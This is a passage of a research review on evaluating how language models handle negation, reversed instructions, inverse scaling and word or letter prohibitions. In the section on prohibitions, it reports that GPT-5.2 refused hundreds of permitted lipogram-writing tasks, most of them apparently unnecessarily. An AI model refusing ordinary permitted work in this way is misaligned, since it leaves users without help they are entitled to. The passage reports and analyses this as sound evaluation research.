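With only the skeptical instruction, Llama3-8B would have scored 83%. The earned counts are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers searched the reasoning for set phrases and may have missed others. The collapse in accuracy on the same rule sets under the credulous instruction is stronger evidence, because it depends only on the answers. Llama3-8B got at most two of the 30 pairs right. Its two scores add up to 27, close to the 30 that the mirror identity gives for a model that answers every question yes or no and ignores the change of instruction.

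Checking the reasoning on all the rule sets revealed more correct answers with wrong derivations. Among Llama3-8B's correct answers with a checkable claim, 39% included a claim that contradicted the certified solution. The figure was 14% for Qwen2.5-coder and zero for the three strongest models. However, fewer than half of the open models' correct answers contained a checkable claim.

### Forced choice, free text and missing answers

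A tester can use forced choice, which compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels, as Farajidizaji and Raina did for sentiment, or let the model write freely and extract the answer. Forced choice always gives a readable answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that it suited base models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret.

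Forced choice is a worse fit for instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first token (a word or part of one) are a very poor predictor of what these models go on to write, especially on topics where they are likely to refuse. Forced choice records a label even when the model would have refused. It also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, for example by writing "This is positive, so the opposite is negative." Its answers may therefore be much worse than those it would give after reasoning.

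Scoring free-text answers introduces its own errors. For arithmetic, Farajidizaji and Raina took the last number in the reply as the answer. A model that correctly wrote "24, which is twice 12" would count as having reverted, although the prompts reduced this risk by asking models not to explain their answers. Bao and colleagues had a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1. On questions whose right answer was "undefined", its reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but its response ended with the matching letter only 26% of the time. In some of the mismatched cases the model switched to a different answer, and in others it stated the conclusion in prose that the parser misread.

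Leaving out unreadable replies can make a model's accuracy seem to improve when it gets no more answers right. Bao and colleagues tried a prompt that tells models to work out the truth value of every statement before answering. On 44 rule sets, Llama3-8B's accuracy on readable replies rose from 49% to 62%, which they count as an improvement. But the model got 21 of the 44 right (48%) both times, while its unreadable replies increased from one to ten. The other two open models improved by either measure.

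### Several right answers and model judges

Open questions can have more right answers than the tester has listed. Zhou and colleagues first compared one usual answer with one reversed answer, such as "frog" with "dog". A model that strongly preferred "cat", also a right answer, would still fail if it ranked "frog" above "dog". When they averaged over several acceptable answers of each kind, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4–8 points in all six models. The gap between standard and negated prompts remained large, so relying on a single pair of answers explained only a small part of the failure.

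Many testers use another model to judge free-text answers. The first judge for *Inverse IFEval* agreed with human-verified scores in 88% of cases. Choosing the judge model and prompt format separately for each type of instruction, and adding detailed scoring rules with examples, raised agreement to 98%. That figure is a little optimistic if the same answers were used for tuning and for the final check. An untuned judge that is wrong 12% of the time could easily hide a difference of a few points between two models.

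Judges can also make mistakes with negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests whether image generators leave out what a prompt excludes. It measures judges' agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On negated statements, the best judge scored 60.7, about the same as people's agreement with one another (59.7). When the question to the judge was negated, every judge's score dropped to between 2.3 and 43.5. It is therefore safer to ask a judge "Is there a dog in the picture?" and reverse the verdict than to ask a negated question.

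Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their judge whether two answers meant the same. In the check on Gemma 3 12B's answers, people nearly always agreed with the judge about whether an answer was repeated. The check on whether a changed answer was the right kind of thing was much weaker. It covered only 39 answers, and the judge and the human majority agreed on 33. Both accepted the answer in all 33, so the check gives no evidence that the judge can spot an unsuitable one. This makes the study's very high rates of suitable answers less certain.

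### Averages over different wordings

When Farajidizaji and Raina told the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to return the opposite sentiment of financial news sentences, it gave the true label 55.5% of the time on average across three wordings of the instruction. The standard deviation across the wordings was 45.13 points, which is possible only if the model gave the true label less than 10% of the time under one wording and about 80% of the time, on average, under the other two. The model therefore followed the instruction nearly always under one wording and mostly failed to under the others, whereas the average alone would suggest it was guessing.

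In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such differences with instructions that all ask for an answer of exactly *N* words. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly *N* words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than *N*". Across six wordings, the mean was 42.5% and the gap between best and worst was 21.2 points. They recommend reporting the mean, the worst score and the gap. Adding wordings can lower the worst score but never raise it, so it is comparable only between models tested on the same set.

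A control cast doubt on whether the word "avoid" caused the low score. In nine of the models, "avoid" lowered compliance by 21.1 points, while an affirmative sentence that put the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*", lowered it by 18.2. A tester who compared only a positive and a negative wording could have blamed negation for an effect that came largely from length or word order.

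Wording can also change which model ranks first. With "Use no word count except *N*", 24.1% of the pairwise rankings reversed, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. Misunderstanding alone does not explain such effects. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than *N* words" requires exactly *N* words, yet it lowered the models' compliance by 12.2 points.

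The order of the information can affect a model's answer. When Bao and colleagues shuffled their logical rules, which leaves the right answer unchanged, the three open models changed their answer at least once in 54–67% of cases, and the three stronger models did so in 0–15%.

### A checklist

- Give every item under both the standard and the reversed instruction, in separate conversations, and report how many items the model got right under both, only one, or neither.
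- Add a neutral control, such as "foo" and "bar" as labels or a harmless extra word in the question, to measure how much the score changes when nothing conflicts with the prior.
- Use at least three wordings of each instruction, ask people whether they mean the same, and print the score for each wording next to the mean.
- Calculate the reversion rate on the items that the model first answered correctly, and list the required answers, reversions, other wrong answers, refusals and unreadable replies separately.
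- Have people grade a sample with plenty of passes and failures, without seeing the automatic verdicts, and have other people answer some of the reversed items themselves.

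## Comparing models of different sizes

As models get larger, their accuracy on the same reversed-instruction test may fall (inverse scaling), fall and then recover (U-shaped scaling), or rise throughout (positive scaling). In 2022 and 2023, researchers found all three patterns on questions containing "not", sometimes on the same questions. The mirror identity explains inverse scaling, and a small extension explains the other two patterns.

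### One formula for three curves

Take questions with two options. Let *q* be a model's accuracy on the plain question, and let *n* be the chance that it acts on the negation, meaning that it gives the opposite of the answer it would otherwise have given. If the model acts on the negation, it is right whenever its plain answer would have been right. If it doesn't, it is right only when its plain answer would have been wrong. Reversed accuracy is therefore

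*R* = *nq* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.9, this gives 0.1 when *n* = 0, 0.5 when *n* = 0.5, and 0.9 when *n* = 1.

The slope of reversed accuracy *R* with respect to plain accuracy *q* is 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the fraction of the time a model acts on the negation. At *n* = 0, each extra point of plain accuracy lowers reversed accuracy by a point. At *n* = 0.5 it has no effect, and at *n* = 1 it raises reversed accuracy by a point. So when models act on the negation less than half the time, better question answering lowers their reversed accuracy.

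Larger models may also have a higher *n*. The table shows the reversed accuracy of three imaginary families of models whose plain accuracy rises in the same way. In the middle family, *n* is 0 in the two smallest models, then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the next three.

| Plain accuracy | Never acts on the negation | Starts to act on it partway | Acts on it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
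| 60% | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| 70% | 30% | 34% | 66% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 82% |

A tester would report inverse scaling from only the three smallest models of the middle family, but positive scaling from only the three largest.

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to act on the negation whether its plain answer is right or wrong. This is rarely quite true. On the Multi-class Sentiment texts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model changed about 97% of its right labels when told to return the opposite, but only about three quarters of its wrong ones. Using *n* = 0.97 for every text gives a reversed accuracy of 88%, but the actual figure was 90%. The error is small here because the model had few wrong labels, but it could be much larger for a model that often gets the plain question wrong.

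The threshold is higher with four options. Suppose any wrong option is accepted, and a model that acts on the negation picks at random from the three options other than its plain answer. When its plain answer is wrong, it will still be right two thirds of the time, so improving its plain accuracy raises its negated accuracy less. The slope becomes 4*n*/3 − 1, which is negative when *n* is below 0.75. A four-option test can therefore show inverse scaling in models that act on the negation most of the time.

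### The evidence from NeQA

The formula comes from Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, who used it to explain their results on NeQA, a set of 1,718 two-option questions containing negation. Most of the questions are adapted from Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences, for example "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage". The other 500 are school science questions negated using rules.

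The study tested 17 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-3, a further-trained version of it called the GPT-3 Text Series, and models from Cohere and AI21 Labs. Its three main prompting methods were the question alone, the question with a hint, and solved examples with a chain of thought. It also tested solved examples without a chain of thought.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The GPT-3 models are listed from smallest to largest, and the last three rows are successive versions of the largest Text Series model.

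| Model | Plain question | Negated: question alone | Negated: hint | Negated: examples | Negated: examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 44 | 54 | 55 | 51 | 48 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 47 | 54 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
| GPT-3 curie | 61 | 36 | 35 | 51 | 53 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 76 | 33 | 51 | 22 | 65 |
| Text davinci, first version | 88 | 31 | 49 | 9 | 89 |
| Text davinci, second version | 94 | 56 | 88 | 79 | 98 |
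| Text davinci, third version | 95 | 71 | 86 | 80 | 98 |

The four GPT-3 models show inverse scaling with the question alone, U-shaped scaling with the hint, and positive scaling with reasoning. The questions and models are the same each time, so the differences in scaling must come from the prompt.

Some of the other curves are less convincing. These scores come from 100 questions, so chance could move a score near 50% by up to ten points. Zhang and colleagues label the scores of AI21's models with reasoning as positive scaling, but they are 49%, 53% and 51%. They also label the Text Series as U-shaped when given the question alone, but the recovery comes entirely from the second and third versions of davinci. Those versions were trained differently from the first, so their scores don't show that size caused it.

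The 100 questions also come from parts of NeQA chosen because accuracy on the plain versions clearly rose with model size. This selection is reasonable for testing the explanation, which depends on *q* rising. But it makes a steep fall more likely wherever *n* is low, so the results don't show how common inverse scaling is.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two parts separately by testing the models on the plain questions and on telling plain questions from negated ones. Accuracy on the plain questions rose fairly steadily with model size. As size increased, accuracy at telling the two kinds of question apart mostly stayed around the chance level of 50% and then jumped. With the hint, it jumped at a smaller size.

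This second test measures whether a model can recognise a negation, which is easier than acting on it. The third version of davinci told the questions apart 99% of the time. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that is an *n* of 0.98, from which the formula predicts 93% on the negated questions. The model scored 71%, which corresponds to an *n* of about 0.73. The gap was even larger for the first version with the hint, which recognised 94% of the questions but answered only 49% of the negated ones correctly, against a prediction of 79%. Zhang and colleagues say the decomposition is meant to explain the direction of a trend, not to predict exact scores. The gaps suggest that many failures happened after the model had recognised the negation.

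They also showed that training data can change the curve. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews followed by a verdict such as "This does suggest it is good", and varied the share of verdicts that contained "not". After one pass through the data, a share of 0.01% produced inverse scaling on negated verdicts, 0.1% produced a U shape, and 1% produced positive scaling. Training for three passes had a similar effect to raising the share. The models learn negation late because it is rare in the data. Larger models learn it sooner, and longer training also helps.

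### Removing the reversing word

When scores fall as models get larger, a tester can check whether the drop has anything to do with the reversal by deleting the word that causes the reversal. Gupta (2023) did this for "few" in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*. An earlier study had compared the probabilities of typical ("mail") and atypical ("oil") endings for sentences such as "Few postmen carry". It counted the atypical ending as correct and found that larger models did worse.

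Gupta recalculated the scores for the same sentences without "few", and the curves looked almost identical. The test had measured how strongly the models associate postmen with mail, which increases with model size.

Gupta then compared the probability of the same ending after "most" and after "few". Larger models were better at shifting the probability in the right direction, but the best result, from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was only about 61%. The same outputs therefore showed inverse scaling by one score and positive scaling by another. This resembles the difference between reversed accuracy and sensitivity.

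### The Inverse Scaling Prize

NeQA began as an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes. It awarded no higher prizes because no entry demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

The organisers had people answer at least 50 items from each winning task and compared their answers with the official ones. They needed this check because, they note, true/false questions with switched labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling. People agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of items in every task, including the contest's 300-question version of NeQA.

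On NeQA, small models scored around chance, and many model families fell below chance once their training exceeded about 10²² arithmetic operations. Four other winning tasks also require a model to override a habit, but they don't use negated questions.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Habitual output |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake | The corrected sentence |
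| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | The usual ending |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End an alternating sequence unexpectedly | The next symbol in the pattern |

McKenzie and colleagues attribute these failures to two causes. NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression contain an easier "distractor task", such as answering a question as if it were not negated. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do the distractor, and large enough ones may do the real task, which would give a U-shaped accuracy curve. In the other three tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model has learned very well. A larger model may be better at using the prompt, but it also has a stronger memory of the usual answer, so the researchers found the trend harder to predict.

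GPT-4 did well on several of the winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose on one. A decline across smaller models therefore cannot safely be assumed to continue in larger ones.

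A task could show a U-shaped curve without being solved. Wei and colleagues counted NeQA as U-shaped, but even the best model was near chance, and McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM models still did worse on it than the smallest. There were only four PaLM sizes, and performance on NeQA rose only slightly at the end of the curve. Adding a single solved example with a chain of thought helped much more, and performance on NeQA then improved with model size.

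These results all come from models that date from 2023 or earlier, many of which had no instruction tuning, so they show how the curves can arise but are little evidence of how current models perform.

### Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

Farajidizaji and Raina's study from July 2026 is a much cleaner comparison of sizes because all five of its Qwen3.5 models are instruction-tuned and share an architecture and a training recipe. The researchers used three datasets for each of three tasks, which were choosing an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, returning the opposite sentiment, and doubling the answer to an arithmetic problem. They disabled the models' thinking mode, so the results are for immediate answers.

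The table shows the IFFR (lower is better) in percent, averaged over three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
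| FinancialPhraseBank (sentiment) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the rate fell from 95.72% in the smallest model to 4.15% in the largest. On eight of the nine datasets, the 27-billion-parameter model reverted on fewer than 10% of the items it could do.

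Reversed accuracy on the same items shows that the U shape of 2022 has not gone away. It has moved to much smaller models.

| Accuracy (%) | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle, standard | 70.2 | 81.1 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| RACE-Middle, reversed | 31.0 | 19.4 | 25.1 | 75.4 | 95.8 |
| Multi-class Sentiment, standard | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Multi-class Sentiment, reversed | 11.0 | 16.6 | 68.1 | 77.2 | 90.0 |

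On RACE-Middle, the 2-billion-parameter model was better at reading than the smallest one and slightly more likely to ignore the reversal, so its reversed accuracy was about 12 points lower. Reversed accuracy dips in the same way on the two science datasets. On sentiment, standard accuracy was already high in the smallest model and hardly changed with size, so there was no improvement to lower reversed accuracy. Reversed accuracy therefore only rises with model size, as the formula predicts when *q* is flat and *n* rises.

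### The exceptions and the spread

On FinancialPhraseBank, the IFFR rose from 32.54% in the 4-billion-parameter model to 57.29% in the 9-billion-parameter model. This is probably not an effect of size, because the standard deviation across the three wordings was 27 points for the smaller model and 47 for the larger, and the dataset has only 197 sentences. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rise between the same two models was smaller, and the spread was again very large.

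For sentiment and arithmetic, Farajidizaji and Raina also ran the smaller models themselves but used an outside provider for the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter ones, without control over the numerical precision. Both sentiment exceptions appear exactly where the set-up changes. Running the 4-billion-parameter model through the same provider would show whether this is a coincidence.

The exception on MultiArith is harder to dismiss. The IFFR rose from 5.19% at 9 billion parameters to 17.73% at 27 billion, with standard deviations of about 1 and 9 points. Across the dataset's 180 problems, the average number of reversions rose from about 7 to about 31. But the larger model also solved about 34 more problems. If most of its reversions were on those problems, the two models might behave much alike on the ones they both solved. Recalculating the rate on those shared problems would test this.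 The larger model's low rates on the other two arithmetic datasets suggest that something about MultiArith matters as well as size.

The wording mattered most for the mid-sized models. On the three sentiment datasets, the standard deviation of the IFFR was 2–7 points in the two smallest models, 15–47 points in the 4-billion and 9-billion ones, and 1–5 points in the largest. Under nearly every wording, the smallest models reverted and the largest complied. In between, a slightly clearer sentence could decide whether a model complied. Changing the wording might therefore shift a sudden jump in ability from one model size to the next.

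### An order to be wrong and a question with "not"

A 27-billion-parameter model nearly always follows an instruction to choose a wrong option. But Yoon and colleagues found that much stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often give the same answer to a question after "not" is added to it.

The difference doesn't come only from testing different models, since Qwen3.5 9B was in both studies. It repeated 47% of its answers to negated questions, while its IFFR averaged 23% over the nine datasets. The contrast is sharper for Claude Sonnet 5, which repeated 40% of its answers to negated questions but made no mistakes on the inconsistent rule sets when Bao and colleagues told it how to interpret "not".

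One reason is probably that an order makes the reversal explicit. Farajidizaji and Raina's longest multiple-choice wording tells the model to work out the correct option, not to select it, and to select an incorrect one. That can't be mistaken for a typing error, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well be one. The order is also part of the instruction, which the model has been tuned to obey, while the "not" is part of the question it has to answer.

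The tasks also differ in the form of the answer. The prompts in the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks include the wrong answers, and forced choice rules out any other output. Yoon and colleagues use open questions, so the model has to come up with an alternative itself.

A direct comparison would test both kinds of reversal on the same questions. Yoon and colleagues wrote a version of their questions that asked for an incorrect option, but removed it from the benchmark to keep only the four forms of linguistic negation. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the announcement and how much from the form of the answer.

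### Inverse scaling on yes/no questions in 2026

Larger models do better on negated open questions. The answer change rate of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 39.1% at 4 billion parameters to 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion. But the same three models show inverse scaling on Hasan and colleagues' yes/no questions about words such as "probably". The table gives accuracy in percent. The plain figures are calculated from the published results for valid and invalid inferences.

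| Model | Plain question | "Is it incorrect / invalid ...?" | "Is it not correct / not valid ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 50 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86 | 43 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 59 | 68 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66 | 46 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 91 | 78 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 92 | 37 |

For Gemma 3, the plain score and the "not" score add up to about 100% in every row, as the mirror identity requires for a model that gives the same answer with or without "not". Gemma 4 starts out the same way, but its largest model's "not" score rises back to 37%, making the curve U-shaped. By the formula, that model acted on "not" a little over a third of the time. The two largest Gemma 4 models did far better with "incorrect" and "invalid" than with "not".

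The two smallest Gemma 3 models, which are not in the table, don't fit the trend. The one with 1 billion parameters answered "yes" to more than 90% of the negated questions in either form, so its score is little evidence of how well it handles negation.

Larger models have learned more about how people talk, so they may be more likely to treat "Is it not correct that ...?" as a request for agreement. This could explain the falling scores without a failure to process "not". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is far stronger than any Gemma model, got 78% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 21% with "not". If people would also read a question in two ways, inverse scaling might mean that larger models are getting closer to ordinary usage.

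### Size, instruction tuning and written reasoning

Model families usually improve in several ways at once, so comparing an old small model with a new large one cannot show what caused the improvement. The Qwen3.5 results are the best evidence that size matters by itself, at least for explicit orders and within one family. They cannot show what instruction tuning contributes, because all five models were instruction-tuned.

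The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. On NeQA with the question alone, the first Text Series davinci scored 31%, no better than the original GPT-3 davinci's 33%. Its plain accuracy had risen from 76% to 88%, so it had become better at answering questions but not reliable at reversing the answers. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, tuned models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined more steeply on Resisting Correction than untuned ones, but tuned GPT-3 models were among the few larger models that got anything right on Pattern Match Suppression. Tuning also made PaLM worse at following flipped examples in the 2023 experiment. What a model learns from tuning seems to depend on whether the training includes requests that go against habit. A model tuned on thousands of requests for tidy, correct text has practiced fixing mistakes, which is the wrong response when the user wants the mistake repeated.

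Written reasoning has the clearest effect. The NeQA results help isolate it because Zhang and colleagues tried solved examples with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the first Text Series davinci got 9% of the negated questions right, close to the 12% it would have got by answering them as if they weren't negated. With reasoning, it got 89%. Solved examples alone had made it ignore the negation more consistently, perhaps because it learned the answer format from them but not the reversal.

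Reasoning did not help the smallest models on NeQA. GPT-3 ada and babbage stayed at 48%, and their accuracy on the plain questions was no better than chance, so they had no reliable answer to reverse. A reasoning model can also be too weak for its task. DeepSeek-R1 32B, which writes out long chains of thought, got only about half of Bao and colleagues' inconsistent rule sets right.

Most of the 2026 failures come from models that were not allowed to reason, or whose settings are unknown. GPT-5.2 followed far more of Camassa and Shiller's task instructions when it could reason, which suggests that some of these failure rates would fall a lot if the models could reason.

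A tester could separate the three causes by giving the same items, with and without a chain of thought, to base and tuned versions of one open model family at several sizes. Each comparison would then change only one thing. The items should include both an explicit order and a plain "not", because a model's results on one poorly predict its results on the other.

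## Testing prohibitions in open-ended answers

When a test uses labels or fixed questions, the tester knows the right outputs in advance. A prohibition such as "Do not use the word 'funny'" allows any response without that word, so the tester cannot list every right output. The tester instead uses a checker, usually a small program that searches the response for whatever the instruction forbids.

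### What a checker can get wrong

Suppose a model is told to describe a film without using the word "funny". It writes "Here is a description without the word 'funny'", then gives a description that avoids the word. A program that searches the whole response for the word will record a failure.

Before trusting the checker, the tester has to decide whether "funnier" counts as a use of the forbidden word "funny". The tester also has to check that the response is useful, because an empty response can't break the rule, and find out how often the model would use the word if it weren't forbidden. If only 3% of its ordinary descriptions contain "funny", a compliance rate of 97% is no evidence that the prohibition had any effect.

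Mentioning the forbidden thing can distort the results a lot. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 rules at a time, with a program checking each rule. One rule banned a letter of the alphabet (a lipogram). The models failed this rule 5,267 times, and Vasileva sorted the failures by cause. In a refusal, the model says the task can't be done and uses the letter while explaining why. In a restatement, it uses the letter when repeating the rule, as in "no letter 'k'". The table shows seven of the models.

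| Model | Real violations | Refusals | Restatements | Upper/lower-case artefacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 72 | 28 | 46 | 0 | 146 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 235 | 1 | 52 | 0 | 288 |
| Grok 4.1 | 427 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 443 | 0 | 0 | 493 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 511 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 566 | 3 | 30 | 29 | 628 |
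| All 15 models | 4,022 | 989 | 210 | 46 | 5,267 |

About a quarter of the failures were not real violations. GPT-5.2 had the third-highest number of failures among the 15 models but the third-lowest number of real violations, because 90% of its failures were refusals.

Most of those refusals were probably unnecessary. GPT-5.5 received the same prompts and failed the letter rule only 58 times, so it must have followed the rule on at least 385 of the 443 prompts that GPT-5.2 refused. It may have broken another rule on some of them.

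The count of real violations is probably still too high. Vasileva's first search for restatements found 8, a broader one found 114, and the final table lists 210, so the number found depends heavily on the search phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out the tags that mark the final answer in 27% of its responses, so the program checked everything the model had written in those cases. Its first forbidden letter typically came 1% of the way into the text, where a model might still be discussing the rules.

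The models were much better at avoiding a forbidden word than a forbidden letter. When the ban was the only rule, they avoided the word 98% of the time but the letter only 47% of the time. Overall, they avoided forbidden words 90% of the time. Most words are easy to do without, but a common letter turns up in almost every sentence.

Vasileva also gave the models rules that contradicted each other. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers written as digits, the models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. When one rule banned the letter "e" and another required the word "telephone", they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. So the models didn't always favor requirements over prohibitions. In both cases, they usually followed the rule that was easier to satisfy in ordinary prose.

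### Does naming a word make it more likely?

A prohibition should be hardest to follow when the forbidden word is the obvious thing to write. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer with exactly one English word. Rana first measured the probability of the natural answer, then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

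| Probability of the word before the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The model broke the rule more often when the prior was stronger, but the ban still had a large effect. Rana's figures imply that in the last group, it lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average. Negative constraints "backfire", in the words of the paper's subtitle, on only a minority of the prompts.

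The evidence for backfiring comes from comparing failures with successes. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the forbidden word, which happened on 624 prompts. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes, so most failures happened without a rise. But failure was more common when the ban raised the probability (41% of prompts) than when it did not (22%).

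The biggest rises came where the word had been unlikely to begin with. In the group where it was least likely, the ban raised its probability by an average of 41 points on the 62 prompts the model failed. However, these prompts are in the comparison because the model ended up choosing the word. Across all 1,004 prompts in the group, the average rise was about one point or less.

Rana's explanation is priming, in which mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it. In some of these cases, Qwen may simply have taken the answer from the ban, since another model had confirmed each forbidden word as the best answer to its question. For example, if Qwen didn't know a country's currency, "Do not use the word 'forint'" would supply it. Banning an unrelated word would show whether a mention alone raises a word's probability. Rana suggests bans that don't name the word, such as "Do not mention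 any cities", but leaves testing them to later work.

One sign of priming did not distinguish failures from successes. The model's attention went more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. The first version of the paper did not include this comparison.

The one-word format also makes the rule unusually hard to follow. A model that is forbidden to answer "Paris" can't write "the city on the Seine" instead, so it often has to give a wrong answer. The test therefore partly measures whether the model will give a worse answer when told to.

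### More room to comply

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card, and the others try to guess it. A model playing the game can comply in many ways. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave two open models 194 Italian cards and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. Their checker also rejected words with the same root as a forbidden word, and the prompt stated this rule.

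When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, between 24.7% and 34.0% of descriptions happened to avoid them. When the prompt banned them, Google's Gemma 3 4B complied on 91.2% of the cards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4% when it could reason and on 72.2% when it couldn't.

The 72.2% therefore describes one model in one setting and isn't typical of small models, since Gemma is much smaller and did far better. Turning off reasoning in gpt-oss-20b raised its failures from about 5 cards to about 54. Its developers trained it to reason before answering, so turning reasoning off may put it at a particular disadvantage. Even then, if the failures were independent, it would have broken the rule for about 6% of the words, given five forbidden words per card. That is far below the 44% in Rana's hardest group, although the models and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

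The checker has one flaw as a test of instruction following. It fails any description that contains the target word. Using that word is against the rules of Taboo, but the prompt didn't include that rule.

Candussio and colleagues also blocked the forbidden words while the model was writing, which raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5% with one method and 96.4% with another. These figures don't measure how well the model follows instructions, because it had no choice, but the descriptions are useful for comparing quality. When Gemma was the guesser, the target was among its ten most likely words for 17.0% of the descriptions written with the second method, compared with 11.3% of those Gemma wrote when only told to avoid the words. Models may write vaguer descriptions to avoid breaking the rule, but the difference is only about 11 cards and could be chance.

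### The same rule in different words

These studies each used essentially one wording of the ban. The word-count test by Zhan and colleagues changes only the wording of the rule, so its results can be used to compare kinds of negation. The table shows how often 11 models complied with the six original wordings across 100 tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Wording | Type | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
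| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words | Complex negation | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly *N* words | Positive | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words | Avoidance | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than *N* words | Direct negation | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words | Direct negation | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | Avoidance | 28.9% |

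The double negative "Do not fail to" did not reduce compliance, and the two avoidance wordings differed by 18 points, so the number of negative words does not determine compliance. A later run added exclusion wordings. "Use no word count except *N*" had the lowest compliance, at 18.7%, compared with 49.2% for the positive wording in the same run.

The top three wordings in the table all contain the phrase "exactly *N* words", and the bottom three don't. The pattern holds across the whole audit: the three variants that keep the phrase were at most 6.7 points below the standard positive wording, while the eight that drop it were 8.6 to 30.5 points below. Perhaps the models respond to the familiar phrase and give little weight to the words around it. This is only a guess, because the wordings differ in other ways too. It is easy to test with "Do not answer using exactly *N* words", since a model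 that responds to the phrase alone would wrongly write *N* words.

In another test, the model had to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance averaged 77.4% across six models with the positive wording, 55.3% with direct negation and 44.3% with avoidance. Most failures under avoidance came from leaving the keyword out. With a seventh model included, the share of responses without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. The models seem to have applied the prohibition to the keyword itself instead of to the wrong number of uses.

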